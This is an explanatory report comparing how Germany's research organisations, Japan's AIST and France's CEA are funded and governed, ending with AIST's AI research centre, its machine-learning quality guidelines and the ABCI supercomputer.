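The *Fraunhofer Society* does applied research and depends on winning contracts. Its 75 institutes belong to one legal body but operate as separate profit centres. According to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Finances*, institutional funding covers no more than a third of its budget. In 2025, every 10 million euros of its contract research came from roughly these sources:

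- 2.9 million from institutional funding;
- 3.1 million from companies, including licence fees;
- 3.0 million from projects for the German federal and state governments;
- 1.0 million from the EU, foundations and other sources.

German governments therefore still paid for nearly 60% of the work. But an institute must compete for most of that money, which gives it a strong reason to find out what companies and ministries want. The mix of funding also spreads the risk. Federal project funding fell by 11% in 2025, while income from industry rose by 11% to a record 966 million euros.

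An institute that loses its customers is in trouble, however good its science. According to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Innovations for People and Markets*, Fraunhofer introduced an indicator in 2025 of whether each institute can survive under this funding model. It covers current finances, the balance of income sources and long-term capacity for innovation. Managers also use it to prevent crises, so they presumably don't expect every institute to stay viable without help.

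The Helmholtz centres pursue long-term missions and run large facilities under shared seven-year funding programmes. According to the Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, about 14,000 scientists from more than 130 countries used these facilities in 2024, and researchers from outside Helmholtz accounted for about 70% of the use.

The *Leibniz Association* has 96 independent institutes, which work in fields from engineering and economics to the humanities. The Association's description on idw, a science news service, also mentions research museums, scientific infrastructure and advice to policymakers. The institutes share no single type of research, but all are important beyond their own region.

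The table combines these organisations' figures with figures from *Das deutsche Forschungs- und Innovationssystem* (2026), a chapter of the German federal government's research report, the Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation.

| | Main work | Budget | Federal and state shares of institutional funding | External revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck | Open basic research | €2.6 billion (2024) | 50:50 | About 12% |
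| Fraunhofer | Applied and contract research | €3.6 billion (2025) | 90:10 | 71% of contract research |
| Helmholtz | Long-term missions, large facilities | €6.2 billion (2024) | 90:10 | 36% |
| Leibniz | Varied institutes of national interest | €2.3 billion (2024) | 50:50 | About 28% |

The percentages in the last column aren't fully comparable, because Fraunhofer's figure excludes defence research and large building projects, while Helmholtz's includes money for managing grant programmes on behalf of others. The differences between the organisations are still large. Fraunhofer has a bigger budget than Max Planck but was due to receive less than half as much joint institutional funding in 2025, 1.03 billion euros compared with 2.28 billion.

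Separate organisations make it easier to apply rules that suit each kind of research. If Max Planck directors had to earn 30% of their budget from companies, many would have to change their research subject. Fraunhofer's institutes might lose touch with industry if they had Max Planck's grants. But with separate organisations, a discovery often has to move between them before anyone can use it, and the people who understand it best may not move with it.

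Where an institute sits in the German system depends as much on history as on the kind of research it does. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics works on nuclear fusion, a long-term mission that needs very large machines. It was an associate member of Helmholtz until the end of 2020 but now gets its institutional funding through Max Planck.

### Institutes that answer to a ministry

German ministries also have their own research institutes, which do *departmental research* (Ressortforschung). The Robert Koch Institute, for example, advises the health ministry on infectious diseases. The economics ministry has the national metrology institute (PTB), which maintains measurement standards, and the Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources (BGR), which advises on geology and raw materials.

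According to the Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation, each German federal ministry is responsible for research in its own area. It can use its own institutes, work continuously with an outside research body or pay for a single study. Its institutes test and approve products, assess the effects of policies and help to write rules and technical standards. They do research partly to perform these legal duties competently.

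A ministry's own institute is the closest German equivalent to a standing expert advisory body. If a minister had to decide within a month whether to restrict a chemical, a Max Planck director could decline to help, a Fraunhofer institute would normally want a contract, and a Helmholtz centre would have to take people away from an agreed programme. The ministry's own institute would have to answer, and it may already have tested the chemical. Its staff also know how the ministry works and what a new regulation has to contain.

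But the institute also depends for its budget and tasks on the ministry, which may dislike its answer, and it has no independent members or shareholders to defend it. Outside review helps somewhat. The Wissenschaftsrat evaluates federal and state research institutes as part of its regular work, so a ministry that neglects an institute's science risks public criticism, though a review comes too late to settle an urgent dispute.

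Routine work can also displace research. If a laboratory has to approve 500 products a year and its staff stays the same size, research is the easiest work to postpone. After ten years, its experts may know the old tests well but have little experience with new technology. Departmental institutes are also not covered by the 2012 Academic Freedom Act, which makes it harder for them to offer scarce specialists higher pay.

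### Computer security in every kind of organisation

Germany divides its research organisations by type of work, so several of them can study the same subject, and nearly all of them study computer security. Helmholtz has CISPA, its information security centre in Saarbrücken, and Max Planck has an institute for security and privacy in Bochum. The interior ministry can also turn to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which warns the public about software flaws and certifies products.

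Two Fraunhofer institutes run ATHENE, a national centre for applied cybersecurity, with three universities in Darmstadt and Frankfurt. Its researchers study how to protect power grids, transport systems and other critical infrastructure. A single electricity company has little reason to pay for research that also protects its competitors, so this work doesn't fit the usual contract model well. The federal research ministry and the state of Hesse therefore fund ATHENE for the long term, split 70 to 30. Its budget was 26 million euros in 2025. ATHENE is part of Fraunhofer, but its funding looks more like that of a Helmholtz mission.

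Fraunhofer also keeps defence research outside its normal funding model. Seven institutes spent 162 million euros on it in 2025, of which 93 million (57%) was institutional funding from the defence ministry. That is about twice the share of institutional funding in Fraunhofer's contract research. Even Germany's main contract research organisation seems to need steadier funding when the state is the main customer. A body that tests AI models for the government would probably need it too.

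In Heilbronn, eight Fraunhofer institutes are pooling their work on AI and digital technology with support from a private donor, the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. When several institutes work on the same subject, a government has more places to find a specialist, and one group can check another's conclusions. But the government can also be left with several small teams, none of them responsible for the whole problem.

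### AIST's public tasks and its work with firms

In Japan, a geologist who maps the country, a physicist who maintains the voltage standard and an engineer who develops a product with a company could all work for AIST, while in Germany they would probably work for three different bodies. In fiscal 2024, AIST produced 11 new geological maps and three new reference materials, which laboratories use to check their measurements. It also had 718 joint research contracts with companies and answered 2,565 requests for technical advice that year.

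Haruhiko Obara, AIST's chief technology officer, says the institute devotes roughly half of its research resources to projects, about 30% to getting results into use and about 20% to basic research.

The best argument for combining these activities is that people with different skills can find each other. Shibakami's team spent about a year trying to make an adhesive from Euglena without success. In 2023 the team met Nao Terasaki, an AIST expert on adhesives for cars and aircraft. Together they developed one that bonds aluminium with a strength of 30 megapascals, matching the best epoxy adhesives used on car bodies. It separates easily when heated, which could make old cars easier to recycle. Shibakami thinks the invention might never have found a use without Terasaki.

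Public tasks can also produce skills that become valuable later. AIST's predecessors developed voltage standards based on superconducting devices. Obara believes this experience is a large part of why AIST now has Japan's new centre for quantum computing and AI.

AIST chose these examples for its own report, so they probably make collaboration look easier than it usually is. A large institute can also have departments that rarely talk to each other. Still, in the Euglena project, Shibakami didn't know he needed an adhesive specialist until the work was going badly, so he could hardly have written one into a contract at the start.

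Companies contribute knowledge as well as money. AIST and a private partner developed a system for making hydrogen from sewage sludge and installed it at a treatment plant in Kagoshima Prefecture. AIST's researchers understood the underlying technology, while the company knew much more about building plants.

### Where AIST's money comes from

AIST's budget for fiscal 2025 was 149.7 billion yen, or about 940 million euros.

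| Source | Billion yen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operating grant | 98.5 | 65.8% |
| Grant for facilities | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Research commissioned by the government | 4.8 | 3.2% |
| Research commissioned by others | 23.4 | 15.6% |
| Other income, including joint research | 22.0 | 14.7% |

Public agencies, as well as companies, commission research from AIST. The funding agency NEDO, for example, pays for a project in which AIST makes liquid fuel from carbon dioxide. Money from such agencies probably explains why AIST's pay disclosure gives a higher figure, 84%, for the state's share of its income.

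AIST also divides the budget by purpose. It assigns 16.6 billion yen, or 11% of the total, to support for the wider innovation system, such as measurement standards, geological information and facilities that companies can use. The operating grant covers only 53% of this, compared with 67% of the much larger budget for research and its practical use. Fees and contracts for the shared facilities may bring in much of the outside money, while the geological work may depend more on the grant, since few firms would pay for a geological map.

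### AIST Solutions

AIST set up AIST Solutions, a wholly owned company, in 2023 because it lacked marketing skills. The company's staff look for business problems that AIST might be able to solve, then propose joint projects. If a customer agrees, AIST's researchers do the scientific work. AIST Solutions also leads the licensing of patents and know-how, and certifies and supports start-ups that use AIST's technology.

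This arrangement lets researchers spend less time looking for customers, and a subsidiary can probably hire salespeople more easily than a public research agency. AIST wants to put the income back into research. Its president, Kazuhiko Ishimura, who isn't a neutral judge because AIST owns the subsidiary, credits it with getting results into use faster and starting large joint projects.

Selling technology still brings in little compared with doing research. In fiscal 2024, AIST certified three new start-ups and earned 1.03 billion yen from intellectual property, less than 1% of its budget for the following year. One successful company could eventually change these figures, but AIST can't count on that when planning its geological survey.

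A sales company also creates a possible conflict of interest. It might arrange a large joint project with a firm that makes sensors, and AIST's metrologists might later have to check the accuracy of those sensors. Even if the metrologists work honestly, a competitor would have reason to worry about bias. AIST could reduce the problem by separating the people who negotiate contracts from those who test products.

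### Does industry money crowd out public tasks?

AIST wants to rely much more on outside money. In fiscal 2021, for every yen it received from companies, it received about three from competitive public programmes and about seven from its operating grant. By the end of its current period in March 2032, it wants equal amounts from all three sources and total funding of about 200 billion yen.

| Billion yen, approximate | Fiscal 2021 | Target for 2032 |
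|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 67 |
| Competitive public funding | 30 | 67 |
| Operating grant | 70 | 67 |
| **Total** | **110** | **200** |

Money from companies would have to grow almost sevenfold, while the operating grant stayed about the same. The resulting mix would closely resemble Fraunhofer's. But AIST also has to map volcanoes and maintain the national standard for the kilogram. In Germany, ministries fund institutes separate from Fraunhofer to do those jobs, and these institutes don't have to earn a third of their income from companies.

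The target could hurt public tasks even if nobody cuts them deliberately. In 2021, each yen of operating grant supported about 0.6 yen of outside work, and under the new mix it would have to support 2 yen. If a company pays for a researcher's time but not for her laboratory, electricity and administration, the grant has to cover those costs. AIST may also postpone public work such as a new map until the next year, because a company with a contract probably won't wait.

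The evidence that work for outside funders displaces open research is suggestive but weak. AIST's paper output fell between fiscal 2020 and 2023 while its external funding rose, as one would expect if this was happening. But those years included the pandemic, and Japan as a whole has slipped in highly cited research. Paper counts are also a poor measure of public tasks such as calibration and mapping.

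AIST's recent emergency surveys show that it still responds to disasters. Crowding out would probably affect slow, less visible work first, such as updating an old map of a quiet region. The 11 maps from fiscal 2024 can't show whether this is happening without comparable figures for several earlier years.

Kazuya Masu, who directs the quantum and AI centre and used to run the Tokyo Institute of Technology, finds that AIST focuses more on short- and medium-term projects than a university does. He doesn't present this as a failing, and he thinks AIST's researchers could pay more attention to national strategy. But he also wants them to have time to write papers, because the research behind those papers supports the commercial work.

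AIST says it can do both mission and open research. It points to the 20% of its research resources that go to basic work, and it is setting up a programme to support researchers' own ideas. It has also hired many more permanent researchers and stopped putting new ones on fixed-term tenure-track contracts, which should make long projects easier. Ishimura says AIST fully recognises the importance of research that supports society's knowledge and resilience.

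The 20% share for basic research may be hard to maintain. If it applied to the whole budget, basic research would have cost about 22 billion yen in 2021 and would cost 40 billion under the 2032 target. Companies rarely pay for open research. If the operating grant covered all the basic research, the money left for geology, standards and everything else would fall from about 48 billion to 27 billion yen. Competitive public grants could cover part of the shortfall, but they usually last only a few years. A separate, protected grant for the public tasks would be safer.

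AIST's work on semiconductors is a good argument for keeping such steady funding. AIST has studied advanced chips since 2001, but Japanese manufacturers were leaving the industry at the time, and it couldn't find companies to work with or to use its results. In 2022 the government's plans to revive the industry led to the launch of Rapidus, a company that intends to mass-produce cutting-edge chips in Japan. AIST now runs the country's only pilot line for prototyping the newest type of transistor on full-size silicon wafers. Meishoku Masahara, who directs its semiconductor research centre, thinks that after another ten years of neglect Japan would have had to rely on foreign experts. If AIST had needed companies to pay for a third of its work during the years when it had no industrial partners for chips, its managers would have had a strong reason to end the research.

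## CEA's move from atomic energy to general technology research

France founded CEA to work on atomic energy, but CEA has also run a semiconductor laboratory, Leti in Grenoble, for almost 60 years. Leti grew out of a team that built electronics for nuclear research. Much of CEA's other civil work also began as a sideline of the nuclear programme. Ministers asked CEA to take on some new fields, and its own scientists pressed for others.

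### A nuclear agency close to the government

Jean Toutée of the Conseil d'État drafted the ordinance that created CEA, according to *Pioniere von gestern, Wegbereiter von morgen*, CEA's exhibition on its history. In the published version, *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (Journal officiel, 1945), ministers explained that CEA had to be very close to the government because atomic energy could affect the country's fate, but that it also needed great freedom to work well. The head of the government therefore chaired its governing committee, while private law applied to its management. The ministers called this freedom exceptional and did not want it to set a precedent.

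CEA's tasks covered all of atomic energy. It had to do research for science, industry and defence, find raw materials, build industrial-scale reactors and advise the government on international agreements. Joliot-Curie's team started France's first reactor, Zoé, on 15 December 1948. In February 1956 France set up a committee for military research on atomic energy, the forerunner of CEA's military applications directorate, according to Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956, la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire* (2026). France exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960.

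The state was the main force behind these programmes, but CEA's leaders, especially the high commissioner, also insisted on strong basic research. *Rapport d'évaluation du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique* (2009), by Hcéres's predecessor AERES, describes how this widened CEA's work. Reactor engineers needed physics and chemistry. CEA employed biologists to study the effects of radiation on living things long before it had a medical mission. Computing probably grew because engineers had to simulate reactor cores and warheads that they couldn't freely experiment on.

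### The engineers behind Leti

In 1957 the nuclear centre in Grenoble set up an electronics department, where about 20 researchers worked on an experimental reactor. They built a clean room in 1963 and began making transistors. Two years later they had an integrated circuit with ten transistors. The department became Leti in 1967 at Michel Cordelle's initiative, according to CEA-Leti (2024).

In an interview published by CEA Tech (2017), CEA's technology arm, Leti's director recalled that a handful of CEA's electronics specialists had pushed for this step. They had been serving CEA's other researchers and insisted on a laboratory of their own. Its first director, Cordelle, liked to describe initiatives as acts of indiscipline that had succeeded. In the 1970s his successor, Jacques Lacour, noticed a promising type of chip in the United States and founded a company, EFCIS, to make it in France.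 This led to the creation of STMicroelectronics, now a large European chip maker.

This is Leti's own account, and institutes tend to favour stories about rebellious founders. The state's needs also mattered, because CEA later found other uses for several skills that the state had funded for nuclear purposes. Serge Durand, then director of CEA's Cadarache centre, traced its skill in microelectronics to the radiation-resistant circuits needed for warheads. In ITER's *A for "Atomic"—and now also for "Alternative"*, Durand gave two more examples. Experience with very high temperatures led to work on biofuels, and the search for materials that resist neutrons led to nanomaterials for solar panels.

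CEA and the university also had unusually good relations in Grenoble. The physicist Louis Néel gave the nuclear centre a scientific council with six members from CEA and six from the science faculty, according to *La connivence entre physiciens de 1950 à 1975* (2000). AERES noted that Saclay, near Paris, had similar institutions close together but hadn't managed to combine their skills, perhaps because it lacked someone like Néel. CEA's success in electronics therefore can't be entirely due to its legal form or its nuclear budget, which Saclay also had.

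### New energy missions and a longer name

The government took more of the lead in the next expansion. Encouraged by Leti's success and CEA's own ambitions, it gave CEA national responsibilities in renewable energy and nanotechnology. On 14 December 2009 President Nicolas Sarkozy announced that the Atomic Energy Commission would add "alternative energies" to its name. A budget act made the change official in March 2010, according to Areva's *Official name change for the CEA*. Areva, a nuclear company whose main shareholder was CEA, explained that "alternative" meant alternative to fossil fuels, so the new term included nuclear power, which the name already covered.

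CEA's *Rapport annuel 2010* presents the name as recognition of research that had been under way for years. This is plausible, since Durand said at the time that CEA already studied every renewable source except wind and hydroelectric power. He estimated that 60% of its activity was still nuclear. Enerzine reported that CEA's next contract with the state put more effort into solar energy for buildings, batteries and biofuels, and that the state planned to raise CEA's grant by 6.5% by 2013. But a separate investment programme provided 900 million euros for two nuclear projects, the Jules Horowitz research reactor and Astrid, a prototype for a new generation of reactors.

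In a 2018 mission letter to CEA's new administrator general, François Jacq, the prime minister asked CEA to speed up the energy transition. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the priorities were energy storage, digital technology for energy systems, and ways to combine nuclear power with renewables.

In 2020 CEA's managers replaced the nuclear energy directorate with one for all energy. Liten, the institute for solar energy, batteries and other new energy technologies, didn't join it until the start of 2024, so that the teams could first get used to each other's methods. The directorate is also supposed to understand technologies that CEA doesn't develop. A minister who wants to compare a small reactor with solar panels and batteries can now ask one directorate, which has less reason than a purely nuclear one to favour the reactor.

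Some people took the merger as a sign that CEA was withdrawing from nuclear energy. Work on Astrid had stopped in 2019, and CEA's new strategy listed "energy transition" as a priority but had no separate heading for nuclear power. In 2022, the president set out a new energy strategy that opened new prospects for nuclear power. Hcéres welcomed the merger but urged CEA to make its commitment to nuclear research clearer.

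CEA now describes itself as a *research and technology organisation*, a European term for non-profit bodies that work with public or private partners on everything from basic research to new products. CEA's leaders chose this label, and Hcéres doubted that French universities understood it. CEA belongs to the same European association as the Fraunhofer Society and Helmholtz, but is an unusual member because it does so much basic research. Since January 2023 its branding has not spelled out the initials CEA, partly so that people associate it less with its historical work, but the long name from 2010 remains its legal name.

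### Where the civil money goes

CEA's civil research received 2,168 million euros in 2023, excluding dismantling work. The main state grant provided 1,107 million, and a special grant for the Jules Horowitz reactor provided another 150 million. The remaining 911 million, or 42% of the total, was external revenue. Between 2019 and 2023, about half of the external revenue came from companies and half from public partners.

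The Hcéres committee also obtained figures on how CEA divides its resources among its four civil priorities. The amounts in the table are based on the assumption that these shares apply to all of CEA's civil income.

| Priority | Share in 2023 | Approximate amount | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy transition | 39.2% | €850 million | Reactors, solar power, batteries, hydrogen |
| Digital transition | 33.5% | €726 million | Chips, quantum computing, cybersecurity |
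| Medicine of the future | 7.5% | €163 million | Brain imaging, portable diagnostic devices |
| Basic research | 19.7% | €427 million | Physics, nuclear fusion, climate science |

CEA presents energy, digital technology and medicine as its three great transitions, but it spends more than four times as much on digital technology as on medicine. The committee warned that this presentation could mislead outsiders about what CEA does. Nuclear research is also hard to find in these categories because fission comes under energy and fusion under basic research.

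CEA's technological research depends much more on external revenue than its basic research does. In 2018 the state grant covered about a quarter of the budget of the technological research directorate, which includes Leti, according to the earlier evaluation by Hcéres. The basic research directorate raised 29% of its budget from outside.

CEA's managers have worried about this dependence. In 2009 they told evaluators from AERES that they were limiting technological research because too many contracts would weaken their control over CEA's programme. AERES thought they could safely accept more industrial partners, since most of the civil money was public. But it also found that recurring state funding covered only 19% of microtechnology research in 2008, when chip makers were in a precarious position. CEA has since become the main public laboratory for industry in France, and by its own count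 it does 47% of the research that companies commission from the country's public laboratories.

### How CEA separates military and civil work

The military applications directorate, which is responsible for warheads and warship reactors, has five centres of its own. Valduc handles the nuclear materials for the weapons, and Le Ripault works on the non-nuclear materials. Cesta designs the complete warheads and has a giant laser for experiments.

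CEA's civil and military budgets are also separate. In 2008 it reported a surplus of 3 million euros for civil work and another of 27 million for defence. In 2018 the military side had 1.8 billion euros and civil activities had 2.2 billion. Only 4% of the military directorate's budget came from external revenue, so it has little need to look for customers. Separate budgets protect the weapons programme if a civil project overspends, though the two sides still compete for state money when the government prepares its budget.

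Hcéres evaluations exclude CEA's military directorate and any work that other parts of CEA do for it. The public can therefore read a detailed assessment of CEA's solar research, but not of its warhead research or the civil laboratories' contribution to it.

CEA's civil and military sides still belong to one organisation. The head of the military directorate sits on CEA's executive committee with the three civil research directors, and all four directorates take part in a programme on high-performance computing and AI. The military centre near Paris has a very large computing centre that civil researchers also use. CEA has secured funding to install an exascale computer there as part of the national computing service for scientists. Such a machine can do a billion billion calculations per second.

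Teams from the military, energy and basic research directorates also share a plan for improving nuclear data, the measurements used in simulations of a reactor core. A physicist could publish measurements of how neutrons pass through a metal, and a weapons designer could then use them in secret. Knowledge can also move from military to civilian research. Le Ripault, for example, works on fuel cells and hydrogen storage as well as weapon materials.

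The Hcéres committee considered CEA's ability to combine academic research with strict secrecy a particular strength, and suggested it could help with civil subjects such as cybersecurity at sensitive sites. The examples support this view, but the committee saw only part of the exchange between civil and military researchers. It couldn't judge, for instance, how often secrecy prevents a civil researcher from using what a military colleague already knows.

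### Useful breadth or a search for new work?

CEA's supporters can argue that its range of skills lets the state change research priorities without founding a new laboratory each time. When the EU decided to support its chip industry, CEA could lead a pilot line for new semiconductor technology because Leti had worked on chips since the 1960s. CEA now has more than 200 full-time equivalent staff working on quantum computing, with expertise from all four directorates.

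Breadth can also help the state keep skills it has temporarily stopped asking for. If CEA had existed only to build Astrid, most of its reactor physicists would probably have left after 2019, and France would have had to replace them when nuclear energy came back into favour. But CEA had other work, and it accounted for about a third of French publications on nuclear fission between 2018 and 2022.

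Critics can reply that a large organisation will always look for new missions to justify its staff and budget. This concern is not new, and a 1977 Sénat report already had a section on CEA's diversification and subsidiaries. In 2009 AERES found it unusual for one body to have so many and such varied national missions. It thought the case for combining them was not entirely obvious and that the quality of the results was the best justification.

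By that standard, CEA does better in some fields than in others. The table shows its share of French scientific publications from 2018 to 2022.

| Field | CEA | Comparable French body |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 30–36% | – |
| Particle and nuclear physics | 14% | – |
| Microelectronics | About 7% | – |
| Systems and communications engineering | 5.0% | Inria, 4.9% |
| Computer science | 1.9% | Inria, 13.2% |
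| Life sciences | 1.5% | Inserm (medical research), 17.2% |

CEA's papers on physics and biology receive more citations than the world average for their fields, but those on engineering, computing, chemistry and materials receive fewer. These weaker fields are central to CEA's newer missions, and a larger share of its papers in them have industrial co-authors than at five comparable European organisations. Citations probably undervalue this work, since an engineer who spends a year making a company's chip more reliable may produce something valuable that few scientists will cite.

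CEA's record on patents and start-ups looks better. It files 650 to 700 patents a year, half of them on digital technology, and licence income covers the cost of maintaining the portfolio. CEA's teams had created 250 start-ups by the end of 2023, and CEA reports that 80% survive for ten years, which Hcéres considers unusually high. The rate may partly reflect careful selection, since CEA concentrates on companies with advanced technology and large investment needs.

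Overlap with other public bodies is a more serious problem. CEA overlaps with IFP Énergies nouvelles in renewable energy, and the state shares the blame because it approved the strategies that led to this. Inria leads French research on software and algorithms, but only one of its roughly 230 teams is joint with CEA. In 2024 the state asked CEA to run a national research agency for digital components and infrastructure, and Inria to run another for software. Hcéres wants the heads of the two bodies to meet regularly and to distinguish CEA's strength in microelectronics from Inria's in software.

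CEA helps ministers decide what the state needs, so the state's approval of CEA's new missions also doesn't prove that each one was needed. CEA leads or co-leads 31 of the 47 national research programmes that the government has launched in two categories since 2021. The evaluators attribute this partly to CEA's skill at proposing ideas. A ministry with few experts may struggle to tell whether CEA's proposal is the best one or just the best prepared.

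The case for CEA's breadth is therefore strongest where a new field builds on equipment and skills CEA already has, as with chips or battery materials. It is weaker in software and medicine, where another public body does much more of the research. CEA may still be useful there as a partner, for example by building brain scanners for medical researchers, but it has less reason to start a large programme alone.

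CEA also still has its old missions to carry out. It has operated most of France's nuclear research facilities, and many have now closed. Dismantling them is slow and difficult because money is short, contractors disagree with CEA over the work, or engineers find unexpected problems. CEA's work on solar panels and chips didn't cause the dismantling costs, but those costs make it harder to pay for new work, particularly now that industrial revenue has fallen.

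The Jules Horowitz reactor is a similar burden, though it also has a future use. It is meant to test nuclear fuels and materials under radiation and to produce medical isotopes. It was part of the 900-million-euro package after the name change, but CEA was still building it in 2025. Hcéres saw signs of recovery after five years of work to rescue the project, and told CEA to keep giving it very high priority. Following this advice will leave managers less money and time for the unexpected opportunities that Hcéres also wants CEA to pursue.

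## AI research inside AIST, the German Aerospace Center and CEA

A big public laboratory seems to do best in new fields that build on equipment and skills it already has. AI is only partly such a field. It needs large computers, which bodies like CEA and AIST know how to buy and run, but it also needs software researchers, whom they find hard to hire. AIST, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and CEA have all given their AI researchers things that a new institute would take years to acquire. The laboratories have also drawn those researchers towards the problems of the industries they already serve.

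### A centre assembled from other teams

AIST opened its Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) on 1 May 2015, with a base on the Tokyo waterfront. Its director, Tsujii, said in *AI Collaborating with Humans in the Real World* that the aim was to create the largest AI research centre in Japan.

AI combines data, computing, search algorithms and language or image processing, so specialists in these fields have to work closely together. Junichi Tsujii had worked at both the University of Tokyo and a Microsoft research laboratory. In an article about a year and a half after AIRC opened, he argued that Japanese universities suit deep work on one subject but make this kind of teamwork difficult. Microsoft had managed it, and AIRC's main task in its first year was to do the same.

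AIST already employed people who worked on AI, which made it much easier to staff its Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC). It moved them into the centre, then added teams from other departments. AIRC started with 77 people and had 348 by the time its director, Jun'ichi Tsujii, described it in an article. The number of full-time researchers had risen from 33 to 90, more than 60 people had come from universities, and companies had sent 17.

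By October 2019 AIRC had 616 people in 14 teams, according to an AIST presentation published by the Cabinet Office. Only 84 were AIST researchers assigned fully to the centre, and another 36 also had duties elsewhere in AIST. Most of the others were contract staff, such as postdocs, or visitors from universities and companies. This let AIRC grow quickly without hundreds of permanent posts, but many of the people who gained experience there were likely to leave.

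About 30% of AIRC's permanent staff came from abroad, compared with about 4% across AIST. A large institute can apparently let one unit recruit very differently from the rest.

### Where outside money took the work

About 80% of AIRC's research money in 2019 came from outside AIST, with 60% from public programmes and 20% from companies. According to the presentation, the centre therefore had to respond to government policy and to what companies wanted.

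AIRC's slogan was "AI for Real World", and most of its teams worked on practical subjects such as factories, medical images, care services and satellite data. The machine learning theory team had 21 people, counting contract staff and visitors. The language and knowledge team had 39, and a team that simulated crowds and other social behaviour had 67.

These were sensible priorities for an institute whose job is to help Japanese industry. But a centre that depends so heavily on outside money can't easily put 100 people on a subject, such as language models in 2019, before a ministry or company asks for it.

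AIST listed the strengths it offered its AI research centre, AIRC, as its broad range of research, its links with universities and companies, and its neutrality as a public body. It listed its weaknesses as the rigidity of a government organisation, the work needed to comply with rules, and systems designed for the average of many fields, which did not necessarily suit AI. AIST responded by promoting special rules for AIRC.

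The complaint about rules designed for the average unit is probably the most important one for any state that wants to put an AI unit in an existing laboratory. An 11-month recruitment round may be tolerable in geology, where candidates have few other employers. The AI unit has to ask for an exception and persuade managers who also answer to dozens of other units. AIRC was one of AIST's 46 research units in 2019, though AIST considered it a flagship.

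### AIRC's present topics

AIRC's *Research Teams* now lists eleven teams. Several keep the practical emphasis, working on medical diagnosis, infrastructure maintenance, and computer models of the human body for testing product designs virtually. Newer teams study *agentic AI*, which here means systems that combine data with structured knowledge to understand human activities, and *embodied AI*, which learns from robots and other physical experience. The embodied AI team wants to build general models from data that doesn't exist on the internet. This may be a better opportunity for AIST than copying the leading chatbots, because the team can draw on AIST's robotics.

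AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo develop Swallow, a family of language models for Japanese. The researchers took Meta's Llama models and trained them further on Japanese text, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

In 2026 AIST's agentic AI team advertised for postdocs to make language models more reliable. According to the notice, they would measure how uncertain a model is, find ways to tell users about that uncertainty, and reduce *hallucinations*, the false statements a model presents as fact. They would also judge answers on qualities besides accuracy, such as caution and consistency. This work is directly relevant to testing frontier models, but the posts are for contract staff, so AIST may lose the expertise when the contracts end.

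AIRC lists "building trust" among its main themes and wants to lead research on how AI can fit human values where there is no clear measure of success. The subject overlaps with safety research on frontier models, but AIRC's examples come from healthcare, urban development and quality of life.

AIST also does AI safety work outside AIRC. An AIST brochure lists AIRC as one of six research units in the department for information technology and human factors. Another unit, for intelligent platforms, studies how to manage AI safety and make better use of AI computing. A third works on security, including hidden malicious functions in chips. AIRC's cloud computing team, which helped build AIST's AI supercomputer, ended in 2021, and AIRC's data platform team moved to another unit in April 2025.

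This arrangement makes sense because chip security and medical imaging need different people. But an official seeking AIST's opinion on a new language model might need to consult three units with three directors. A large laboratory is attractive for its range of skills, but that range only helps if someone is responsible for bringing the skills together.

### Guidelines for machine-learning quality

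AIST's most distinctive contribution to AI safety is a set of guidelines for companies, the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*. According to the AI Quality Management Initiative, an AIST consortium for companies, AIST began the project in 2018, published the first edition in 2020 and reached the fourth in 2024. AIST also used the work to contribute to an international technical report on AI in safety-related systems.

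Engineers can check ordinary software against its specification because a programmer wrote the rules it follows. This is much harder with a machine-learning system, which gets its behaviour from data. The solution described in DigiARC's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* is to set quality goals, then meet them by controlling the development process and evaluating the system.

Suppose a company sells a camera system that looks for cracks in bridges. It might decide that the system can miss no more than one dangerous crack in 1,000. It would then have to check that the training pictures include wet concrete, shadows and old repairs, and test the system on bridges that were not in those pictures. A guideline can't settle whether one in 1,000 is good enough, but it can make the company less likely to overlook conditions such as wet concrete.

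In May 2025 AIST published the first edition of its *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (Generative AI Quality Management Guideline). Researchers from three AIST units worked on it with a committee of experts from companies and universities. The experts gave their personal views as engineers. Companies can choose whether to follow the guideline.

A public laboratory such as AIST is well placed for this work. Competing companies may accept it as the host of a common guideline, and its staff can keep revising the guideline for years. One weakness is that industry experts help write the advice their industry will follow. This would matter more if a regulator made the voluntary guideline compulsory.

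The state uses the results. The *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute has an appendix on the fourth edition. AIST is also extending the work. Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), a summary of a joint release in May 2026, reports new guidance on AI that combines text, images and other data, as well as methods for checking AI in healthcare and daily life. AIST's partners included a public funding agency, a university and two companies.

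However, the generative AI guideline is for companies that build products on top of such models. It should help a bank that wants a reliable chatbot. To find out whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, a government needs a different kind of test, in which specialists try to make the model behave dangerously.

### Three versions of the ABCI supercomputer

AIST's other big asset for AI is the *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure* (ABCI), a computer that has run at its Kashiwa centre, near Tokyo, since August 2018. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) describes the computer's versions. The table gives their speeds in exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) for half-precision arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers and is common in AI.

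| | ABCI 1.0 | Extension for ABCI 2.0 | ABCI 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2018 | 2021 | 2024, fully in 2025 |
| Servers | 1,088 | 120 | 766 |
| Nvidia AI chips | 4,352 V100 | 960 A100 | 6,128 H200 |
| Peak speed | 0.55 exaflops | 0.30 exaflops | 6.22 exaflops |

AIST's AI computer, ABCI 3.0, has only about 40% more AI chips than the first version but is eleven times as fast, so most of the gain came from better chips. A state that wants a modern AI computer therefore has to keep buying new hardware. AIST bought new chips every three years, and even those it bought in 2024 belonged to a generation that Nvidia was about to replace.

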